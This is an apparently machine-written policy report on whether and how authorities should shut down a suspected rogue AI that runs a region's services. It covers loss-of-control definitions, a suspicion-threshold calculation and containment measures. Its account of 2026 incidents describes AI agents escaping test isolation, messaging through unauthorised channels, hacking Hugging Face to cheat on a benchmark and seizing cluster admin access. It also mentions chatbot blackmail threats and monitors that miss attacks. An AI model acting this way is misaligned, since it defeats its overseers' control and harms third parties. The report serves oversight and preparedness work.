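# Shutting Down or Negotiating With a Suspected Rogue AI That Controls a Population

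## An AI that holds power over people, and the choices open to those who suspect it

A rogue AI acts outside human control and against what its developers and users intended. Stopping one is mostly a technical job while it runs in a laboratory's data centre and nobody outside depends on it. Once a population relies on it for water, wages or medicine, the job becomes legal, political and moral as well, because whoever switches it off may hurt the people they mean to protect. They may also have to decide without proof that the system caused the deaths or failures that made them suspect it.

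Nobody knows of an AI system that controls a population today, so anyone studying the case has to reason from law, strategy and planning exercises, and from several much smaller incidents in 2026.

Most of the planning literature speaks of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, defines this as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating beyond the control of any person or body, where regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Operators who switch off a misbehaving system without much trouble have not lost control in this sense. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, requires only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous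 system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In the loosest usage, loss of control happens daily. The same article gives a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, of 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026.

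Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found no agreement among existing definitions of loss of control and proposed a scale instead. They place scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps requiring great sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as human extinction would be. The scale is more useful than a yes-or-no definition to someone who has to act, because they need to know how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt.

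An AI could do all of this without being conscious. Bengio and colleagues define deception and persuasion by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and it makes sense to understand the claim that a system "threatens" people in the same way.

### Four forms of control

Control of a population is power over people through the services they depend on, the institutions that govern them, threats, or persuasion.

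The clearest way for an AI system to hold power over people is to control services they depend on. A system that balances a power grid could cut off a suburb's electricity, or supply too little, without giving anyone an order. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the risk from a system's surroundings depends on how critical the processes around it are (energy grids and financial systems rank high), what channels it has for affecting the world, and what its operators authorise it to do. Humans can hand over all of these, so a system that a regional authority has put in charge of the water supply does not need to break into anything to have this power.

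Power over institutions is harder to see, because the officials keep their titles. In a benefits office where software ranks the claims and clerks approve the ranking, the clerks formally decide, but they may not often overrule the software. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when the correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. Bengio and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which doctors' unaided detection of tumours fell by about 6% after some months of working with AI. These settings are very different from a ministry, but in both, human checks weakened where people relied on the software.

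A system could also rule by threat. With access to a city's payment network, it could tell officials that it will wreck the network if they try to remove it. Chatbots have already made threats they had no means to carry out. One user of an early version of a leading chatbot reported a message, which nobody had intended, that began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Such threats could give a system control if it had a credible ability to carry them out. Bengio and colleagues write that a persistent rogue system would need, among other things, offensive capabilities that deter attempts to regain control.

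An AI could also hold power through persuasion. For example, a companion app that millions of people confide in could tell them, the week before a vote on its licence, that the inspectors want to take their friend away. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT has so many users that even this small share is a large number of people, but the estimate doesn't show whether they would act on the chatbot's behalf.

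### What control changes

Shutting down an AI that controls a population can cause collateral harm, meaning harm to the people who depend on it. Containment means cutting the system off from the computing, networks and power it needs, and hospitals and pumping stations use the same networks and power. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) grades containment measures by the severity of the incident and warns that the loss of power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. How much collateral harm to expect depends on the system's entrenchment, which is how heavily the services and institutions people rely on have come to depend on it.

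The people under the system's control may not want to be rescued, perhaps because it supplies electricity more reliably than the old utility did. Bengio and colleagues expect that, as people grow more attached to AI, some may try to free systems from their restrictions on ethical grounds. A government that acts against a popular system will be opposing part of its own public, and it will struggle to tell whether people support the system because it serves them well or because it has cultivated their support.

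Outsiders cannot find out whether an AI is harming residents simply by asking them. If one system runs the meters, compiles the hospital statistics and writes the notices that explain each power cut, residents may be harmed without knowing it. It is also possible that they are fine and a neighbouring government is imagining an atrocity. Residents' testimony is normally among the best evidence of how a regime treats people, but here it could just repeat what the suspected AI has told them.

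All of this can happen without a hostile AI. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, in which an advanced AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which has structural causes. Some of those causes act quickly, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for human overseers to keep up. The slow one is dependence, in which people rely on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it, lose control of the infrastructure, or can no longer agree to switch it off. Gruetzemacher calls this gradual disempowerment, after a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction between "active" and "passive" loss of control.

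From outside, control by a hostile AI and gradual dependence on an AI can look alike for years. A town that has forgotten how to run its waterworks depends just as heavily on the AI running them whether that AI is hostile or well-behaved. The difference shows when someone intervenes, because an adversary adapts to countermeasures, while an accidental process tends to stop once somebody breaks the links that drive it. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends stepwise escalation against adversaries and automatic cut-outs for accidents.

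A real case could well be both. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger might be misalignment, meaning that a system behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended, or a malfunction. On this account, the dependence builds up innocently, and the fault or hostile behaviour comes later, when the conditions for a loss of control already exist.

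### The regional case

An invented example, the regional case, combines these difficulties. One AI system runs power, water, hospital supply and payments for four million people. The regional authority installed it openly, and services improved. Then deaths begin to rise in one district but not in the rest of the region. The system's records show short power reductions there, changed delivery times for medicines and some delayed payments, with a reason given for each. No engineer can work out why so many of these decisions affected the same district. Only the system can explain them, and it readily cites a hot summer, an elderly population and a supplier that went bankrupt.

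Several readings fit these facts:

- The explanation is true, and the system is doing its best in a bad year.
- The system has a fault that nobody has found.
- Its designers gave it a poor stand-in for what they wanted, such as the region's average reliability, and it keeps the average up by running one district short.
- It is harming the district and producing false explanations to cover this.

Most people would call only the last of these a rogue AI. But an AI with a badly specified goal also acts against its designers' intentions, and it would meet the definition once the authority tried to correct it and failed. On the scale Stix and colleagues propose, both cases would probably count as bounded loss of control, since the harm is grave and stopping it is possible but expensive.

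Suspicion of a rogue AI has already arisen over real events. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. Mullin also said he was 98 per cent certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. The explanations that emerged were more ordinary: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft. People could find these causes because they could examine the equipment without help from a suspected AI. The regional authority cannot do that, at least at first.

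It does have choices, and it can combine them:

- Investigate. Officials count the deaths themselves, test the water and read meters by hand, so that some of the evidence never passes through the system.
- Restrict. The system keeps running with fewer permissions. It might go on forecasting demand, for example, while a human approves every cut in supply.
- Suspend. Operators stop the system but keep what they need to restart it.
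- Terminate. They stop it with the intention that it never runs again. "Shutdown" is the general word for suspension and termination.
- Negotiate. The authority offers the system something in return for access, restraint or a handover of services.
- Wait. Everything stays as it is while people watch the figures.

Waiting is also risky, because if the system is causing the deaths, more people will die and the system may become more entrenched. Bengio and colleagues call this general problem in AI policy an "evidence dilemma", in which measures taken on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, while delay may leave society exposed. The authority would find little guidance on when to act. Somani and colleagues reviewed AI companies' safety frameworks in 2025 and found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

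### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The nearest well-documented event was a break-in by AI agents that controlled no population. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The company had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally and was running under reduced safeguards.

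METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, with roughly two and a half days of activity inside its systems. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

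The agents behaved differently from one another. Some read the message board, called what they saw unethical and took no part. One stopped because the attack looked unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The effort gained them nothing. Most already had the string of text that the test asked for, and they carried on to satisfy a further check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain.

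People were slow to notice what the agents were doing, and each group saw only part of it. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand the messages between agents. Security staff at Hugging Face saw a flood of simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and soon concluded that no ordinary human attacker was behind them, according to the Finnish outlet ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, if the date in the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* is right, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI did not start stopping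 the test runs until a security alert on 19 July. The next day it connected its agents with the attack, and it then quarantined the main model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves.

Later episodes suggest that there is still a delay between detecting an escape and stopping it. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI detected another escape within minutes on 20 September, but that the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. The state also alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing. No court has tested either claim. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected.

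The Hugging Face hack fits this report's definition of a rogue AI, which depends on control and intention and does not require malice. OpenAI did not intend the break-in, and for some days it did not control the agents. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, did not think the AI was rogue. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the system had done what its developers asked and had cheated to do it. His point is a fair one against the idea that the AI rebelled, though he made it in July, before the fuller reports of August.

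Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "significant" loss of control in remarks quoted by the Hindustan Times, but added that such events have so far stayed in cyberspace. It does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control by stopping its own test runs, and it looks like a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues. The report's judgement in February that AI systems had shown control-undermining behaviour only in rudimentary forms and in particular laboratory settings is now out of date, because these agents kept up an attack on another company's live systems for days.

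Nobody depended on the agents in July, which is the sharpest difference from the regional case. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on the availability of its products, and it could stop the runs without cutting off anyone's water. It has since told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule is probably wise for a laboratory, where a pause does little harm. In the regional case, it would cut off power, water, hospital supply and payments for four million people if staff couldn't rule out an alert within half an hour.

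## How much suspicion is enough

The officials in the regional case could wait years for proof that their system is rogue, because the system itself produces most of the evidence. Environmental regulators have long faced a milder version of this problem when they decide whether to restrict a chemical before anyone has shown that it does harm. Much of their debate concerns the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against serious but unproven threats.

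### The precautionary principle and its critics

The weakest of these rules only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. In Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments agreed in 1992 that where serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, they should not put off cost-effective measures merely because the science is still uncertain. An official who followed this rule could not ignore the deaths because nobody had traced them to the system. She would still have to decide whether a shutdown would prevent enough harm to justify the harm it would cause.

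In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at the Wingspread centre in Wisconsin and agreed on a much stronger standard. They wanted precautionary measures against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on the people who propose the activity. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting, and its *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains the text.

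Under the precautionary principle in the Wingspread Statement, the regional authority would apparently have to switch the AI off today, because the principle requires someone to show that the system is harmless and nobody can. But a shutdown also threatens health, by stopping pumps and delaying medicines. Whoever proposes it can't show that it is harmless either, so the same principle seems to forbid it. The statement does ask decision-makers to examine every alternative, including no action, and to involve the people affected. That is good advice, but it doesn't settle which alternative to pick.

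The legal scholar Cass Sunstein sees this as a general problem. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argued that the strong precautionary principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each creates some risk. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may lead a country to burn more coal. A stricter limit on arsenic in tap water may make small water companies close, leading people to dig wells that contain more arsenic. His example closest to the regional case is the Soviet decision to relocate 400,000 people after the Chernobyl accident. It isn't clear that the move did more good than harm to people's health, given the anxiety, depression and suicides that relocation can cause.

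Sunstein argues that the rule is popular because people apply it to whichever risk they happen to be looking at. They fear a danger more when it comes easily to mind, and when an outcome is frightening enough, they may stop asking how likely it is. After a year of news about escaped AI agents, a rogue system comes to mind much more easily than a faulty router, as the official speculation about the November 2026 outages suggests.

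None of this counts against the weak rule, which Sunstein calls sensible. He thinks the response should then match the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The regional authority could likewise start by counting deaths itself, then warn residents, then restrict the system as the evidence grows stronger. It would still need to know how much evidence justifies a shutdown.

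The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to save a core of the strong rule by limiting when it applies. He starts from maximin, the rule that one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, lists the four conditions under which Gardiner would use it:

- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
- The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.
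- The precaution costs very little.
- Every alternative might end in catastrophe.

A shutdown in the regional case fails at least two of these conditions, because it may not work and it may kill people. The conditions fit better earlier, when the authority was deciding whether to connect hospital supply to the system. Refusing would have had few downsides and would certainly have kept the hospitals independent of it.

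Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy. Several rival rules would recommend the same precaution, so the easy case says little about what to do when the precaution is expensive or unreliable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further. It describes a handful of precautionary practices in navigation and denies that anyone can rank them from weak to strong.

Steel answers Sunstein with proportionality, which he splits into two tests, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle can't justify a precaution it also counts against. Efficiency then picks the least burdensome of the remaining precautions. In the regional case, a rule against "anything that might kill thousands" fails the consistency test because it rules out both the AI and the shutdown. If the authority raises the threshold to hundreds of thousands, a shutdown that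 kills a few thousand passes, provided it works. But it fails again if a botched attempt could provoke the system into killing hundreds of thousands. So the shutdown's reliability matters at least as much as the number of people it kills when it works, and the arithmetic supports this too.

### The suspicion threshold

Steel lets the required level of evidence vary by case. One way to set it is to find how likely the system must be to be rogue before shutting it down has lower expected harm than leaving it alone. This probability is the suspicion threshold.

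Let p be the probability that the system is rogue, and H the harm that a rogue system will do if officials leave it alone. The expected harm of leaving it alone is then pH.

A shutdown causes the collateral harm K whether or not the system is rogue. If the system is rogue, the shutdown works with probability q. If it fails, the region suffers H anyway, plus some extra harm R, perhaps because the system retaliates. The expected harm of a shutdown is therefore K + p(1 − q)(H + R), and officials do better to shut the system down when

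K + p(1 − q)(H + R) < pH

Collecting the terms in p gives p[qH − (1 − q)R] > K. The threshold is

**p\* = K / [qH − (1 − q)R]**

The expression in square brackets is the average harm a shutdown attempt prevents when the system is rogue. It has to be positive, or the attempt makes things worse even without counting K.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rogue system would kill 400,000 of the region's four million people if nobody stopped it. Suppose also that a shutdown would kill 4,000, and that a failed shutdown would lead to 200,000 deaths on top of the 400,000. The table gives the threshold for these figures, and for a shutdown that kills 40,000 people instead.

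| Chance that the shutdown works (q) | Threshold if K is 4,000 deaths | Threshold if K is 40,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 100% |
| 1/3 or less | no level is enough | no level is enough |

A threshold of 1.4% sounds reckless. Imagine 70 regions with the same figures, one of which has a rogue system, and suppose that all 70 authorities shut their systems down. The shutdowns kill 4,000 people in each region, or 280,000 in total. In the region with the rogue system, the attempt saves 280,000 people on average, which equals the total number killed. But the other 69 regions have each lost 4,000 people to shut down a system that wasn't rogue, and their officials will struggle to justify those deaths to the families.

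The threshold rises slowly at first as the shutdown becomes less reliable, then very fast. With K at 4,000, officials need certainty when q falls to 0.34, and below a third even certainty doesn't justify a shutdown. An authority that doubts its ability to carry out a shutdown should probably improve that ability before it argues about whether the AI is rogue. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the threshold from 4% to 1.4% without any new evidence against the AI.

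The formula is easy to abuse. Someone who believes the system could kall all eight billion people can set H to that number, and with q at 0.8 the threshold falls below one in a million. Any rumour would then justify a shutdown. This is the neglect of probability that worried Sunstein, now backed by a calculation. Officials can partly guard against it by estimating H from what the system could do through the services it runs. Death counts from real power cuts give some basis for estimating K. There is no comparable evidence for H, R or q, so quoting the threshold to one decimal place implies more precision than anyone's knowledge supports.

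Officials must also decide how much weight to give the worst outcomes. The formula treats a 1% chance of 400,000 deaths as being as bad as 4,000 certain deaths. The philosopher Lara Buchak doesn't think rationality generally requires this. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), she argues that a reasonable person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, and that reasonable people may differ in how much more. When officials choose for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know, she thinks they should presume as much caution as a reasonable person could have. Her argument seems to fit this case well, since the attitudes of the four million residents are mostly unknown.

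One of Buchak's illustrative weightings squares the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Applied to the figures above, it roughly halves the threshold, to 0.7% at q = 0.8 and 2.1% at q = 0.5. But a cautious chooser still leaves the system running when q is below a third, because the worst outcome in the regional case is a shutdown that fails. In Buchak's simple climate model, by contrast, a disaster is equally bad whether or not people took precautions.

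The estimate of p may also be little more than a guess. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes risk-avoidance from ambiguity-aversion. Ambiguity-aversion means acting as if the probabilities were unfavourable whenever one cannot determine them precisely. Buchak considers risk-avoidance the better foundation for precaution. In the regional case, ambiguity-aversion is also hard to apply because q is at least as uncertain as p, and pessimism about p favours a shutdown while pessimism about q favours leaving the system alone.

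### What an alarm proves

Suppose the authority has a statistical test that compares deaths across districts and raises an alarm when the pattern looks deliberate. The test catches 90% of rogue systems and raises a false alarm for 5% of systems that aren't rogue. Now suppose it raises an alarm about a system that officials had given a 0.1% chance of being rogue.

If one in 1,000 systems is rogue, and a test catches 90% of rogue systems but also flags 5% of innocent ones, then a flagged system has about a 1.8% chance of being rogue. Out of 100,000 systems, 100 would be rogue, and the test would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 innocent ones, so only 90 of the 5,085 flagged systems would be rogue. An authority could easily mistake the test's accuracy for this probability and conclude that a flagged system is 90% or 95% likely to be rogue.

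The result depends heavily on the starting probability. One alarm would raise a starting probability of 1% to about 15%, and one of 0.01% to about 0.2%. Officials have no good way to choose between these starting points, because estimating a rate would require a record of AI systems in charge of regions, and nobody has one. The incidents of 2026 are a reason not to start at zero, but they involved agents in tests and training runs, where conditions are very different from those at a water utility.

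If the starting suspicion is 0.1%, one alarm raises it to just above the 1.4% threshold for a shutdown that works four times in five, but leaves it well below the 4% threshold for one that works half the time. Two authorities with the same evidence could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions if one has better engineers and so a more reliable shutdown.

A second alarm raises the suspicion a great deal if it is independent of the first. Another test of the same quality would flag 81 of the 90 rogue systems that the first test caught, and about 250 of the 4,995 innocent ones that it flagged by mistake. The suspicion for a system flagged by both tests is therefore about 24%, which is above nearly all the thresholds in the table for a shutdown that kills 4,000 people.

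Two tests are independent here if whatever caused a false alarm in one would not also cause one in the other. A second analyst who downloads the same death records from the same system is not running an independent test. If a harmless coding error in the records set off the first test, it will probably set off the second as well. If the repeat test flags 95% of the rogue systems and 90% of the innocent ones that the first test flagged, a second alarm raises the suspicion only from 1.8% to 1.9%. A committee could collect ten such reports and feel sure while knowing hardly any more than it did after one.

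Data from the system are also poor evidence that it isn't rogue. If the records are unaltered and a test catches 90% of rogue systems, a negative result would cut a suspicion of 0.1% to about 0.01%. But a rogue system that writes the records might alter them so that the test catches only 10% of rogue systems, and a negative result would then leave the suspicion at about 0.095%.

The useful evidence therefore comes from sources that the system doesn't control, such as undertakers' books or a nurse's own list of late deliveries. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes similar proposals for AI companies. In its loss-of-control scenario, evaluators see a system that mostly behaves like a helpful assistant, and they don't believe they could tell if it were lying. The proposals include regular government interviews with staff, a hotline staffed by trained people, and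 auditors who work inside the company. Employees may trust the system or depend on it for their jobs, so these sources can fail too, but probably not for the same reasons as the system's logs.

Wasil and colleagues also recommend choosing the triggers for emergency plans in advance. This would stop officials from changing the threshold on impulse during a crisis, but a single alarm is a poor trigger for a shutdown. If the authority runs its test every week with a 5% false alarm rate, and the false alarms are independent, an innocent system has a 93% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. A standing order to shut down after any alarm would then very likely cause 4,000 needless deaths. A better standing order would be to send inspectors after the first alarm.

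### What waiting is worth

Sending out inspectors takes time, during which a rogue system goes on killing people. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) can help determine when inspections are worth the delay. Sunstein argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. The idea comes from finance, where an investor can pay for the right to decide at a later date. The option is valuable because the buyer will know more when deciding whether to use it.

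In the regional case, the authority might pay for crews who can run the pumps by hand and valves that open without a network. It can do this while it is still unsure about the AI. These preparations make a later shutdown less deadly and more likely to work, and they remain useful in an ordinary power failure if the AI turns out not to be rogue.

Irreversibility doesn't always favour the same choice. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes, and he separates the value of keeping options open from the loss of something unique. People who die in a shutdown are as irreplaceable as people who die because nobody ordered one. Suspension clearly keeps more options open than termination, because officials can examine the intact system and restart it if they were wrong. Leaving the system fully in charge keeps their options open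 only while they can still shut it down. They could lose that option without deciding to give it up, for example if the last people who know how to run the waterworks without the system retire.

The invented figures give a rough estimate of how many deaths more evidence could prevent. After one alarm, with q at 0.8, the expected number of deaths is about 7,100 if the authority leaves the system alone and 6,100 if it shuts it down at once. If the authority first runs an independent test of the same quality, and shuts the system down only if that test also raises an alarm, the expected number falls to about 2,900, assuming the test takes no time. Most of the reduction comes from not shutting down systems that are not rogue and pass the test.

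The test is therefore worth running if the delay would cause fewer than about 3,200 expected deaths. The chance that the system is rogue is still only 1.8%, so if a rogue system would kill 5,000 people during a week of testing, the week's delay would cause under 90 expected deaths, far below that limit.

The bigger danger is that the delay makes the shutdown harder. If the system noticed the inspectors and prepared, q could fall, and a drop from 0.8 to about 0.46 would erase the whole benefit of the test. The case for waiting therefore depends much more on whether officials can gather evidence without weakening their own position than on how many people might die during an extra week.

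When a pause harms hardly anyone, as in OpenAI's test runs, K and the threshold are both close to zero, so there is little reason to wait for a second test.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Officials would have to make these judgements quickly, and a set of RAND exercises gives some idea of how they might do so. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players, playing senior US national security officials advising the President. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

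The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted much of the country, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody told them who was behind it. In all four runs they argued over the likely culprit, because nearly everything else they wanted to do depended on who it was. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. They could hardly do that while asking for China's immediate help to lock down networks, which is what they wanted if the culprit was a rogue AI.

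The threshold formula treats "not rogue" as a single possibility in which a shutdown simply wastes K, but the alternatives to a rogue AI may also call for urgent action. If a contaminated reservoir is killing people in the regional case, nobody fixes it during a month spent preparing to shut down the AI.

The players dealt with their uncertainty partly by looking for steps they would not regret, whoever was behind the attacks. They suggested stronger cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and plans to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Sunstein recommends something similar when evidence is weak, although the players would regret cutting off a data centre that a hospital was using. But when they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive and preventive measures,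 even disruptive ones.

The second half of the exercise was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through digital systems worldwide and taking over factories, with unknown motives. In every run the players wanted to strike back. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China. Where they discussed the public's role, some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment the country needed.

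These results are useful mainly as a list of what experienced people ask for. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between runs, and their findings come from notes on the discussions, without a count of who favoured what. The game also gave players a definite answer about the culprit after a week, which the regional authority lacks. The game doesn't show how the players would have acted at a suspicion of 2% or 24%.

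But a definite answer did not make the shutdown much easier. The players doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. They asked which systems were the most dangerous, how to unplug vulnerable infrastructure, and how their emergency measures would affect the rest of society. They had become certain about p but still could not have given a number for q or K.

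## What a shutdown involves and what it costs

A shutdown's chance of working and its death toll depend on what officials switch off. In the regional case, they could revoke a single one of the AI's permissions or black out the whole region. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, powerful AI systems can't be shut off at a single point because they run across many computers.

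### From one permission to the whole grid

The table sets out the main measures, roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Measure | What people would do in the regional case | What residents would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Make a human approve every cut in supply | Some speed and efficiency |
| Isolate | Cut the system's links to outside networks but leave it running the pumps and substations | Payments and deliveries that need those links |
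| Suspend | Stop the system, seal its machines and run services by hand | Whatever staff can't run by hand |
| Terminate | Erase every known copy | The same, with no way to restart and less evidence to examine |
| Shut down networks | Disconnect the region's data centres and internet | Payments, hospital orders and most communications |
| Shut down the grid | Cut the power to everything | Nearly every service, including most of the water |

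The harm doesn't always increase in this order. If crews can take over the pumps within minutes, suspending the AI does residents very little harm. If the valves accept commands only from the AI, suspending it could do about as much damage as a blackout.

Companies already sell tools for the mild end of the range. Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one AI agent or a whole company's account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs to do its work. MuleSoft claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of an office assistant, but the regional authority can learn little from it about a system that also controls the power supply to the building.

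The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises wanted something similar for individual robots, vehicles and control systems. Smith and colleagues report that the players noted the US government would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Some players wanted switches physically built into the equipment, in case its software was compromised. In two of the exercises, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

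### Gruetzemacher's three classes

In a framework published in May 2026, Gruetzemacher grades measures by how much infrastructure they disrupt. An AI system operating worldwide would need five kinds of infrastructure: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. They are listed roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm people, with power the most harmful. A system in a single region could keep running on fewer. The one in the regional case probably needs no robots or factories of its own as long as human crews maintain its machines.

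Class 0 measures, such as closer monitoring or isolating a particular system, affect only one facility. Class 1 measures restrict infrastructure more widely, for instance by shutting down a cloud provider's operations in a region, splitting up networks or disabling robots. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of power and production over a wide area. This could harm billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future.

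In this framework, a class of measures becomes worth using when the incident does about as much damage as the measures would. That is a reasonable starting point, but it matches the suspicion threshold only if officials are certain that the system is rogue and that the shutdown will work.

The classes also fit the regional case poorly. If the AI runs in one data centre, stopping it there is a Class 0 measure, yet it could cut off water and power for four million people, which is the kind of harm Gruetzemacher associates with the higher classes. The classes are based on the infrastructure that officials switch off to stop the AI, and the regional authority also has to count the infrastructure that stops working without the AI. The framework can account for this because Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents by entrenchment, but a planner who looked only at the class number would badly underestimate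 the harm.

Officials must also be able to reach whatever the AI depends on. Gruetzemacher warns that Class 1 measures require this access, and that a capable adversary might have spread to equipment the authorities don't control.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-outs that people install in advance and can reset quickly. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have systems that shut them down when a reading leaves the safe range. In the stepwise escalation against a hostile AI, someone has to authorise each step, with more senior officials authorising harsher steps, and each step stays in place until checks show it is safe to undo.

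The regional authority doesn't know whether it is dealing with a hostile system or an accident. A hostile system might learn what level of activity trips a breaker and stay just below it. Escalation could be too slow for an accident that spreads in seconds. Gruetzemacher concedes that telling the two apart matters a great deal in practice and that the framework doesn't explain how to do it.

A breaker should also fail safe, which for Gruetzemacher means that the system ends up disconnected if the breaker itself is compromised. At a waterworks, the breaker has to disconnect the AI from the pump without shutting off the pump, because people would lose their water. A breaker in the regional case therefore needs a crew or a simple controller ready to take over as soon as it trips.

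An automatic breaker works only if the monitoring that triggers it detects the problem. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. According to Axios, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. OpenAI wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but a company can easily tune a monitor to an incident it has already studied.

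Gruetzemacher mostly rules out automatic breakers for Class 2, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. Blacking out a country should instead require extremely reliable verification and approval at the highest political level. But Gruetzemacher concedes in a footnote that officials are unlikely to get such verification quickly, so by the time they are confident enough to use the most drastic measures, it may be too late for those measures to help.

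### Containment is only half the job

Containment stops the AI from acting freely, but the AI may still exist and could act freely again if officials reconnect the networks. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a second step, "threat neutralization", which means removing the danger before officials relax containment.

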